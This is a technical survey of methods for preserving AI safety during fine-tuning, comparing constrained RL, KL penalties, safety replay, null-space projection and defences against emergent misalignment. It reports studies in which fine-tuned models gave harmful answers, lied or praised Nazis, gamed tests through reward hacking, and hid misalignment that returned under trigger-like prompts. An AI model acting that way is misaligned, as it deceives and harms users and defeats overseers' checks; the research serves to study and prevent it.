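The simplest update rule appears in Safety-GRPO, an algorithm that Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, derive for GRPO training. If $\hat c$ is the average cost of the latest responses and $\alpha$ the step size, then

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\mu+\alpha(\hat c-\ell)\big).$$

If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, the average cost is the share of harmful responses. With a limit of 0.05, a measured average cost of 0.15 and a step size of 1, the multiplier rises by 0.10. It then stays the same if the next batch's average cost is 0.05, or falls by 0.03 if that average is 0.02.

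The model can exceed the limit for some time before the penalty has much effect. Suppose a harmful response earns a task reward of 1 and the safe alternative earns 0. If the measured cost stays at 0.15, the multiplier rises from 0 to 1.0 in ten updates, and the safe response becomes the better choice only after the eleventh. A larger step size shortens the delay but can raise the multiplier too high, making the model give up more reward than the limit requires.

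Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

$$\ln\mu \leftarrow \ln\mu+\alpha\,\mu\,(\hat c-\ell).$$

This keeps the multiplier positive, but it also slows the response when the multiplier is small. With the same excess cost of 0.10 and a step size of 1, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.105, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.101. If a model has been safe for a long time, its multiplier will have shrunk and would rise only slowly in response to new harm. This matters for fine-tuning because it starts from a safe model.

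Safety-GRPO has a different problem. Its reward consists only of the penalty, $-\mu c$, and GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so with a single constraint the multiplier $\mu$ cancels. If one response in four is harmful, the harmful one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, whether $\mu$ is 0.1 or 10. The multiplier can therefore turn the penalty on or off but can't adjust its strength. Its size does matter when there are several constraints to balance, or when the trainer adds a task reward before normalizing.

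Mohri and colleagues derive Safety-GRPO and give its update rule, but they do not test it on harmful prompts. Their language-model experiments use two related algorithms that reward consistent answers on GSM8K and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

### Fixed weights and KL penalties compared with a limit

A trainer could subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward instead of using an adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. With GPT-4 as judge, even the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier.

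In theory, the right fixed weight should do just as well. For a given multiplier and a KL coefficient $\beta$, the best policy has the form from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO, with $\mu c$ subtracted from the reward:

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,(r-\mu c)/\beta}.$$

If the multiplier in an adaptive run settles at $\mu = 1.4$, a run with the weight fixed at 1.4 has the same optimum. By setting a limit instead of a weight, the trainer avoids searching for that number, and the multiplier can change as the model does during training. The experiment tested seven fixed weights but none between 1 and 2, so it does not establish that adapting the weight works better than a well-chosen constant.

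Unlike both, a KL penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. It penalizes a new style of mathematical reasoning as much as an equally large drift away from refusal. A cost constraint leaves the model free to change wherever the cost model detects no harm, and it can make the model safer than it started. But it permits deterioration up to the limit. If the reference model answers 1% of harmful prompts and the limit is 5%, the constraint allows a fivefold increase before it penalizes anything, while a KL penalty penalizes any departure from the reference.

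A constraint also needs prompts that can elicit harm, whereas a trainer can compute a KL penalty on any prompts. (Constrained SFT shares the word but limits changes in token probabilities, with no measure of harm.)

### Ways to meet the limit and still be unsafe

A limit on the average cost depends heavily on which prompts are averaged. If 1% of the training prompts are harmful and the model complies with every one of them, the mean cost is only 0.01. This satisfies a limit of 0.05, so the multiplier falls to zero and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. On a customer's harmless data, the cost stays close to zero. Domain fine-tuning therefore needs a separate set of harmful prompts, with the limit applied only to that set. A KL penalty on the task data has the same weakness.

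Even on harmful prompts, an overall rate of harmful answers can obscure a high rate in one category. If ten categories are equally common and nine produce no harmful answers, a 5% limit allows a 50% rate in the tenth. Safety-GRPO's rule can be extended to this case by giving each category its own limit and multiplier.

Sampling adds more uncertainty. If 5 of 100 sampled responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Two later methods address the weakness of limiting only the average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as aiming for a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD as constraining the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean. The paper's own method keeps the model's weights frozen and balances reward against cost during generation.

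A safety constraint doesn't help if the cost model measures harm badly. The cost models in the three rounds of Safe RLHF correctly classified 84.5% to 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe. If a cost model misses a fifth of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, a measured harm rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%. Training can widen this gap, because harmful responses that the cost model misses keep their full reward and become more common.

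### Installing safety and retaining it

Papers on constrained training often report a "safety alignment tax", the loss of general ability when a developer makes a model safer. Fine-tuning on a customer's data raises the reverse problem. The same tools appear in both settings, but they protect different things:

| | Installing safety | Retaining safety in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | To refuse or redirect harmful requests | The customer's task |
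| What it may lose | Mathematics, coding, instruction following | Its existing refusals |
| Where a KL penalty pulls it | Back towards a less safe model | Back towards a safer model |
| What replay contains | General examples | Safety examples |

A KL penalty that hinders safety training may therefore help to preserve safety the model already has. Safe RLHF uses a general helpfulness reward, which can favour a detailed answer to a dangerous question and so conflict directly with the cost. A reward for correct mathematics gives no credit for answering such questions, so harm would come mainly from side effects of the weight updates, and a constraint might need only a small multiplier to prevent it.

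### SACPO and BSO

Several methods pursue a similar goal without generating responses during training. SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues published in 2024, first trains the model to be helpful and then trains the result to be safe. The formula for the best policy explains why two stages can work. Its exponential splits into two factors,

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,r/\beta}\big]\,e^{-\mu c/\beta},$$

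so the policy from the first stage can serve as the reference model for the second. With perfect optimization and a fixed multiplier, the two stages reach the same policy as joint training. But the trainer has to choose the multiplier in advance, since nothing measures the cost and adjusts it along the way.

*BSO* replaces the learned cost with a yes-or-no safety label and subtracts a constant $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. It trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred one as more helpful. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, BSO makes the safe one the preferred response. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. The loss then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with extra weight on pairs where only the preferred response is safe. The earlier method SafeDPO is a special case of BSO.

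*BSO* compares its method with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using about 27,000 pairs of responses for training and about 3,000 prompts for testing. Its method had the best balance of helpfulness and safety on both models. In a second evaluation of the Llama model, with DeepSeek-V4 as judge, it ranked first on both measures, while SACPO and Safe RLHF were safer but less helpful than supervised fine-tuning.

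These results provide little evidence about general ability, because the experiments include no tests of mathematics, code or knowledge. The main safety score comes from a cost model that the Safe RLHF project released. That model misclassifies about one response in seven, so small differences between methods could reflect its errors.

The experiments do show that a fixed penalty can be sensitive to its settings. The theory guarantees strict safety as $C$ grows without limit, but on the Qwen model a value of 30 worked best, and values of 40 or more made the model less helpful without making it safer. A second setting, which controls the extra weight on pairs where only the preferred response is safe, worked best at 0.2, and at 0.6 both helpfulness and safety collapsed.

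### Null-space constrained policy optimization

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, constrain the update to protect the model's ability on ordinary tasks. Their method, NSPO, runs GRPO with a safety reward from Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and blocks changes that would affect those tasks. It uses no cost limit or multiplier.

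To find those changes, it feeds 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model. For one weight matrix $W$, let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the matrix receives, so that its outputs are $WK$. The method computes the eigenvectors of $KK^\top$ and keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.0005, the directions that these inputs hardly use. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, it replaces each gradient $G$ with $G\,\hat U\hat U^\top$. Since $\hat U^\top K\approx 0$,

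$$\big(W-\eta\,G\,\hat U\hat U^\top\big)K\;\approx\;WK,$$

and the matrix treats the general examples almost exactly as before.

Niu and colleagues trained on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, while the competing methods used the full set of about 27,000. Two of those methods, BFPO and W-DOOR, mix general data into the safety data, the reverse of safety replay. "DPO, helpfulness only" trains on the helpfulness rankings and ignores the safety labels. The first two columns of results show ASR, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses on ordinary instructions.

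| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| | Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 51.7% | 52.6% |
| | DPO, helpfulness only | 57.3% | 89.1% | 60.0% | 91.6% |
| | BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 78.3% | 97.2% |
| | W-DOOR | 2.8% | 30.5% | 71.1% | 91.6% |
| | NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
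| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| | Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% | 57.0% |
| | DPO, helpfulness only | 14.7% | 41.2% | 80.2% | 94.4% |
| | BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| | NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

NSPO made both models much safer and barely reduced their mathematics scores. W-DOOR made Qwen about as safe but lowered its GSM8K score by 24 points. A safety reward can encourage over-refusal, which none of the 14 benchmarks measures and AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions would seldom reveal.

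The Safe RLHF rows are the most relevant to retention, because here the method started from models that already had safety training. It made Llama less safe on all seven safety benchmarks and Qwen less safe on five. On test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, however, ASR after Safe RLHF was only 6.5% for Llama and 3.9% for Qwen. A constraint can therefore appear satisfied on prompts like those in training while a third or more of HarmBench requests succeed.

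The helpfulness reward may have caused the damage on Llama, where training on helpfulness alone also raised ASR sharply. This is a weaker explanation for Qwen, where the same training had almost no effect. Both Safe RLHF models also lost around 40 points on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the training run was badly disrupted, not just that the cost limit was set wrong. Niu and colleagues used the original training scripts, whose settings were chosen for Alpaca-7B and may not suit newer models. The mean cost and the multiplier throughout training would help show whether the problem was limited to the constraint.

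Niu and colleagues also tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with and without it. Models trained without the penalty became safe but lost general ability, while those trained with it kept their ability but gained much less safety, because the penalty pulled them back towards a less safe reference model. NSPO therefore drops the penalty, which also saves time. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds, compared with 108 for GRPO with a KL penalty. This result is not an argument against KL regularization when a customer fine-tunes a safe model, because the penalty would then pull the model back towards a safe reference.

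The projection could instead protect refusals, as in SafeAnchor, which removes the directions that affect safety from the task gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again protects general ability, but it projects away the gradients of general tasks instead of using the inputs to each layer. It describes KL penalties and replay as soft constraints, which discourage a harmful change without removing it from the update. Its projection raised the average gain from safety training from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average combines safety with truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it does not measure how well the model retains its refusals. The protection is approximate because it cancels only the first-order effect of each step on the chosen tasks.

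### The missing three-way comparison

A limited literature search found no study that runs a KL penalty, safety replay and constrained reinforcement learning in the same domain fine-tuning set-up, though one may exist. The published comparisons are partial. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compare replay with distillation, Vennemeyer and colleagues test a KL penalty without replay, and Niu and colleagues compare a KL penalty with projection during safety training. Comparing their numbers directly would mix differences in method with differences in models, data and judges.

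A direct test could start from one safety-trained model and teach it mathematics with GRPO. Every run would use the same task prompts and reward, and every method that needs safety prompts would use the same set, including harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Run | Addition to the task reward | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | The effect of on-policy training itself |
| KL on task prompts | Penalty for divergence on mathematics | General restraint on change |
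| KL on safety prompts | Penalty for divergence on safety prompts | The choice of prompts |
| Safety replay | Supervised loss on written safe answers | Direct training on good behaviour |
| Fixed cost | Constant weight on measured harm | The value of a cost model |
| Constrained RL | Adaptive weight with a limit on measured harm | The value of adjusting the weight |

If the KL penalty on safety prompts worked as well as the constraint, the prompts would matter more than the choice of method, and a provider would not need a cost model. If a tuned fixed weight matched the constraint, the multiplier would add convenience but not safety. Repeating the first four runs with supervised fine-tuning would show how much the ranking depends on reinforcement learning.

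Researchers need to test each method at several settings so that they can compare ASR and over-refusal at equal mathematics scores. Otherwise a method could look better only because it prevented the model from learning. The judge for the final test must also differ from the cost model used in training, because the constrained run was trained to satisfy that cost model and would have an advantage. With the usual thresholds (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing an ASR of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 harmful prompts per model, more than four times the 240 that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used. Each run also needs to be repeated with several random seeds, since extra prompts do not reduce the variation between training runs.

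## Training on subtly harmful advice: KL penalties and interleaved data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared two of the three methods directly in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, though not as ways to preserve refusals. They trained models on subtly bad advice and tested a KL penalty, interleaved examples of good behaviour and three other defences. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to ordinary questions outside the field they were trained on. The KL penalty and the best form of interleaving both reduced such answers by more than 90%, but the KL penalty also prevented the model from learning one kind of harmless task.

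### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models learned to write insecure code, but also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

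Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to narrow down the cause. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other kept the insecure answers but had users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second control rules out the code alone as the cause. The researchers proposed that the original data, unlike the teaching data, imply a malicious assistant.

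Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with reward hacking, in which a model games the tests used to judge its work. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reasoning models among those affected. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training on answers that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A provider that screens uploaded data for harmful content would have no reason to reject such a dataset.

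*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model can fit bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or only on medical questions. In Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the argument, the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights and is more stable, so training tends to reach it first. A defence has to make training more likely to reach the narrow solution or stop the model from learning the advice at all.

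### Four harmful datasets and 24 questions

Kaczér and colleagues used Betley and colleagues' insecure code and three sets of bad legal, medical and security advice that Chua and colleagues had generated with Claude. Each set has 6,000 harmful answers, filtered so that the harm is not obvious, and 6,000 harmless ones for comparison. Kaczér and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 5,400 harmful examples from one set, making one pass in batches of 16, which took about 340 updates. They used a form of LoRA at rank 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, five times the rate in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of objectives.

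The main test has eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. One of the questions from Betley and colleagues' set is "How do I make a quick buck?" GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scores below 50 for coherence. Unlike the attack success rate (ASR), this measure uses questions that do not request anything harmful, so a model could do well on it and still comply with dangerous requests.

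The two rates have to be read together because only coherent answers can count as misaligned. A defence that made the model incoherent would lower the misalignment rate without making the model better aligned.

### How the defences work

The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, compares the tuned model with the reference model on the harmful training examples themselves. With LoRA, the trainer can get the reference model's outputs by switching off the added matrices, so it does not need a second copy of the model in memory.

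**LDIFS** penalizes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. If $\mathbf{x}_\theta$ is a long vector of activations from every fifth layer and every token position, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_\theta - \mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}}\rVert_2^2 .$$

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues designed the method for the image model CLIP in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). It helped CLIP keep its ability to recognize things outside the new task. Preserving only the last layer's features was not enough to do this.

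**Preventive steering** uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, compute one for "evil" by having the model answer the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt and subtracting the average activations. During training, the trainer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

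$$\tilde{\mathbf h} = \mathbf h + \alpha\,\mathbf e .$$

The added vector already pushes the model towards harmful answers, so the weights do not have to change in that direction to fit the data. The trainer leaves the vector out at deployment. Kaczér and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5.

**Inoculation prompting**, one of the six objectives that Vennemeyer and colleagues compared, does something similar with a prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that it works better with prompts that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training. Kaczér and colleagues replaced the default system prompt in training with one that calls the model an evil, malicious assistant. They adapted it from Tan and colleagues, who had found that such a prompt nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1.

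**Interleaving** mixes helpful answers to harmless requests into the harmful data. These examples come from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a largely synthetic dataset, and the default amount is 5% of the task data, or about 270 examples. The replay buffers of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, by contrast, consisted mostly of refusals.

### Choosing the examples by loss gap

Interleaving++ selects examples by score instead of at random. The score favors answers to which an aligned model assigns a high probability and a misaligned model a low one. Training on these answers should counteract the shift towards misalignment more strongly than training on answers that both models would give.

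For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $q$, the loss under a model is the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\ell_\theta(q,a) = -\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q).$$

Kaczér and colleagues compute it for the aligned model and for several models that they have deliberately misaligned. If $\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}$ is the mean over the misaligned models and $\ell_{\text{al}}$ the loss under the aligned one, the score is

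$$s = \frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}} - \ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps short, predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose a full explanation has a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones, while a three-word reply has losses of 0.02 and 0.06. Without $\varepsilon$, the explanation scores 0.5 and the short reply scores 2.0, so the short reply ranks higher. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scores are 0.44 and 0.33, so the explanation ranks higher.

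The misaligned models never include one trained on the dataset under test. When that dataset is insecure code, for example, the scores come from models trained on legal, medical and security advice. This imitates the situation of a provider that has not seen the customer's data.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on these refusals increased the share of incoherent answers to general questions. Interleaving++ therefore drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. Interleaving+ is the version without this filter. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 GPU-hours by the authors' estimate, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

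### Misaligned and incoherent answers

The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions after training on each harmful dataset. The last column gives the percentage of incoherent answers, averaged over the four datasets.

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
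| No defence | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 18.1 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 17.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 | 14.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.3 |
| Random interleaving | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 13.4 |
| Persona vectors | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 4.1 |

Training on bad advice caused much more misalignment than training on insecure code. Training on harmless legal, medical or security answers produced at most 0.33% misaligned answers, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The contrast between harmful and harmless data is weaker for code, because even training on secure code produced 1.34% misaligned answers.

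Interleaving++ had a lower misalignment rate than the KL penalty on all four datasets, but the KL model was far more coherent. After legal training, 2.25% of the KL model's answers were incoherent, compared with 15.02% for Interleaving++, 19.97% for random interleaving and 22.67% without a defence. After medical training, the figures were 0.54%, 10.62%, 13.33% and 11.21%, in the same order. The KL model gave misaligned or incoherent answers to 4.5% of general questions after legal training and 2.1% after medical training, compared with 15.8% and 12.1% for Interleaving++. Among coherent answers alone, the KL model had a slightly lower misalignment rate after medical training, at 1.59% compared with 1.66% for Interleaving++.

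Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Each figure comes from a single training run. The rates are consistent with about 2,400 answers per model, which would mean that KL and random interleaving differ by three answers on legal data. A second table in the paper gives 2.96% instead of 2.21% for the same KL setting, which is enough to reverse the order of the two methods. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge for the main results. When GPT-4o rescored a subset, the ranking of methods stayed the same, but the absolute rates could shift.

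It is also unclear how much of Interleaving++'s advantage comes from the loss gap. With 5% added data, misalignment averaged 2.2% for random interleaving, 2.3% for Interleaving+ and 1.0% for Interleaving++, which suggests that removing refusals mattered more than the loss gap. With 20% added data, the averages were 1.2%, 0.5% and 0.5%, which suggests that the loss gap mattered more. Random interleaving with the refusals removed would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include that test. The loss gap had a clearer benefit for coherence. With 20% added data, random interleaving raised incoherence to 30%, compared with 16% for Interleaving+ and 13% for Interleaving++.

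LDIFS had almost no effect at any coefficient from 0.01 to 1.0. A useful penalty should restrain training at a high enough coefficient, so the values tried were probably too low to test the method. A related penalty on hidden states, learning without forgetting, did keep models safe in Alssum and colleagues' runs on benign data.

### Why the narrow task should stay learnable

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned the bad advice, and they count this as a success because customers who buy fine-tuning want the model to change. Some will want behaviour that looks bad out of context, such as writing vulnerable code for a security course. A defence that blocks every unusual behaviour would fail these customers, so providers would have a reason not to use it. The test also shows whether a defence stops harmful behaviour from spreading or simply stops the model from learning.

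The KL penalty did poorly by this standard. It reduced the share of misaligned answers from 22.7% without a defence to 8.7% on held-out legal questions, and from 51.7% to 35.8% on medical questions. Interleaving++ left both shares almost unchanged, at 21.7% and 52.4%. With persona vectors, the model kept the insecure coding but lost most of the legal and security behaviour.

The size of this cost depends on the KL coefficient. The authors tried five values on the harmful datasets before choosing 0.1 for the main comparison:

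| KL coefficient | Legal training: general questions | Legal training: legal questions | Medical training: general questions | Medical training: medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 25.29% | 22.73% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 23.50% | 22.10% | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 18.38% | 19.57% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 2.96% | 9.20% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 0.00% | 6.60% |

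The KL penalty reduces general misalignment more than narrow misalignment, but it reduces both. Raising the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.1 on legal data removed 84% of the remaining general misalignment and 53% of the narrow kind. No coefficient in the sweep matched Interleaving++ on both measures for either legal or medical advice. On insecure code, however, a coefficient of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% and kept 97% of the narrow behaviour, so a fixed value of 0.1 was stricter than necessary.

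The difference between KL and interleaving may come mostly from the prompts, because the KL penalty here applies to the harmful examples. Kaczér and colleagues also tried interleaving answers written by the original model, which is roughly a KL penalty on general prompts with the reference model as the first argument. At 5% interleaving, this reduced misalignment after training on the legal dataset to 2.54% and left the narrow behaviour intact at 23.4%. In at least one other comparison, which applied the penalty to alignment examples, KL did better than mixed data.

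Many providers would not want the narrow behaviour either. A model protected by Interleaving++ does well on the general questions, but after medical training it still gives misaligned answers to about half of all medical questions. If the bad advice entered the data by accident, the KL model's failure to learn it is a benefit. That failure may also explain part of the KL model's advantage in coherence. The judge rated 43.7% of answers to security questions incoherent when the model was trained on bad security advice, but only 0.2% when it was trained on good advice in the same format, so the judge may have marked some bad advice as incoherent because it was bad.

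### The cost on harmless tasks

To test learning without any harmful content, Kaczér and colleagues invented a task in which arithmetic symbols change their meaning. In tier 0 the symbols keep their usual meanings, and higher tiers permute them. In tier 1, for example, $+$ means multiply and $\times$ means add, so

$$(4 + 2) \times (4 \div 2) - 2 = 8 \times 2 - 2 = 10 - 2 = 8,$$

where ordinary arithmetic gives 10. A second task, FoQA, asks questions in Faroese about short passages. Faroese has about 70,000 speakers, so the model is unlikely to have seen much of it. In the third test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned GSM8K mathematics through GRPO, and the trainer alternated reinforcement-learning batches with supervised batches of interleaved data.

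| Training | Redefined operators, tiers 1–3 | Faroese questions | Mathematics with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0–1% | 0% | 66.33% |
| No defence | 30–38% | 41.60% | 90.66% |
| KL penalty (0.1) | 0–1% | 44.55% | 87.66% |
| Random interleaving (5%) | 29–38% | 40.90% | 91.30% |
| Interleaving++ (5%) | 33–38% | 40.30% | not reported |
| Inoculation prompting | 34–38% | 43.00% | 91.00% |
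| Persona vectors ($\alpha = 5$) | 32–39% | 48.80% | 38.33% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the redefined operators. In tier 0, where the operators keep their meaning, it scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary tuning. The penalty evidently prevented the model from replacing an answer it was sure of, while still allowing training in general.

A coefficient of 0.1 should not have been enough to do this if the code averages both losses over tokens. Suppose the reference model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million. With $p$ as the tuned model's probability and $q = 10^{-6}$, the loss on that token is

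$$-\ln p + 0.1\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right],$$

which is lowest at $p \approx 0.69$. The model would still prefer the new answer. If the code instead sums the divergence over a 20-token answer but averages the task loss, the effective coefficient is 2 and the best $p$ falls to about 0.05. That would explain the complete failure. Vennemeyer and colleagues' coefficient has the same ambiguity, so the two values are not directly comparable. Kaczér and colleagues give no results for a weaker penalty on this task.

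The KL penalty did not hurt Faroese performance in the same way, although the original model's answers never exactly matched the correct ones. The correct answers are passages from the text in the prompt, so the original model may still have assigned them fairly high probability. Redefined operators contradict what the original model had learned, whereas Faroese questions mostly add to it. Customers' tasks probably resemble the Faroese test more often, but how much the KL penalty would hinder realistic work remains an open question. The 3-point gain with KL comes from one run. Five repeated runs confirmed the gains for persona vectors and inoculation prompting, but they did not include KL.

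The GRPO results are averages over three random seeds. The KL penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points, about the same as the standard deviation between undefended runs (2.9 points). Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3% at a coefficient of 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0, below the untrained model. The tables describe a test on 100 problems, although the text also mentions the full test set of 1,319. Misalignment was not measured in these runs, so they show how each defence affects accuracy under reinforcement learning but not whether it prevents misalignment there.

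Persona vectors did well in supervised training but failed badly in this test. The evil vector probably keeps the model from producing the correct answers that GRPO would reward, whereas supervised training supplies those answers.

### Misalignment that the standard questions miss

Interleaving may hide some misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When they added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

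Whether a model gives misaligned answers can depend on whether the prompt shares a topic with the harmful training data. In another experiment, one fifth of the data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to one about a fishing trip were misaligned.

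These mixtures are close to those in the interleaving experiments, where about 95% of the data was harmful. Kaczér and colleagues varied the format of their questions but did not report results for questions that deliberately resemble the training data. Models trained with interleaving could therefore have low rates of bad behaviour on their questions but high rates on, say, general questions phrased as legal queries. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether it has the same weakness. It might do better, since it also suppressed the bad behaviour on questions from the training field.

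Tan and colleagues had already reported that, after inoculation prompting, a system prompt mentioning insecure code could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could do the same, including one that merely calls the model a truth-seeking AI. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, training on the model's own responses reduced GPT-4.1's misalignment under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%.

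### Misalignment that returns with more training

A separate comparison also found a poor trade-off for KL. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, including bad financial advice. At similar levels of learning on the narrow task, KL regularization, inoculation prompting and preventive steering all reduced emergent misalignment less than the paper's own method. The comparison did not include interleaving, so it supports the criticism of KL but not the preference for interleaved data.

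Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method restricts only the internal features that appear to cause the problem. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to identify 20 that can both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, a penalty applies only when one of these features moves past its reference-model value in the harmful direction. Averaged over the six datasets, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and narrow learning by about 4%. However, when they continued training for several more passes with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually returned. Their tests suggest that the model had begun to use other features in the same layer or in earlier layers.

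A KL penalty can suppress misalignment only while it remains in the loss. Kaczér and colleagues report Soligo and colleagues' finding that a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for narrow misalignment to become general. This fits Soligo and colleagues' explanation that the general solution is easier and more stable. The penalty keeps the model at a solution that ordinary training would leave. A provider that still controls the weights could apply the penalty in every later run on the same data. Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether models trained with Interleaving++ stay aligned when the customer continues training without the added examples.

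## A KL penalty on alignment examples compared with training on them

Kaczér and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the harmful training examples, where it directly opposes the task loss. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, applied one to about 300 separate examples of good behaviour. This was one of the two best methods for preventing emergent misalignment in their tests, while adding the same examples to the training data did not prevent it. Kaczér and colleagues had found that interleaving selected examples with the training data worked best. Most of the disagreement is probably because the two studies penalized different prompts and added different examples.

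### Two tasks with an unwanted side effect

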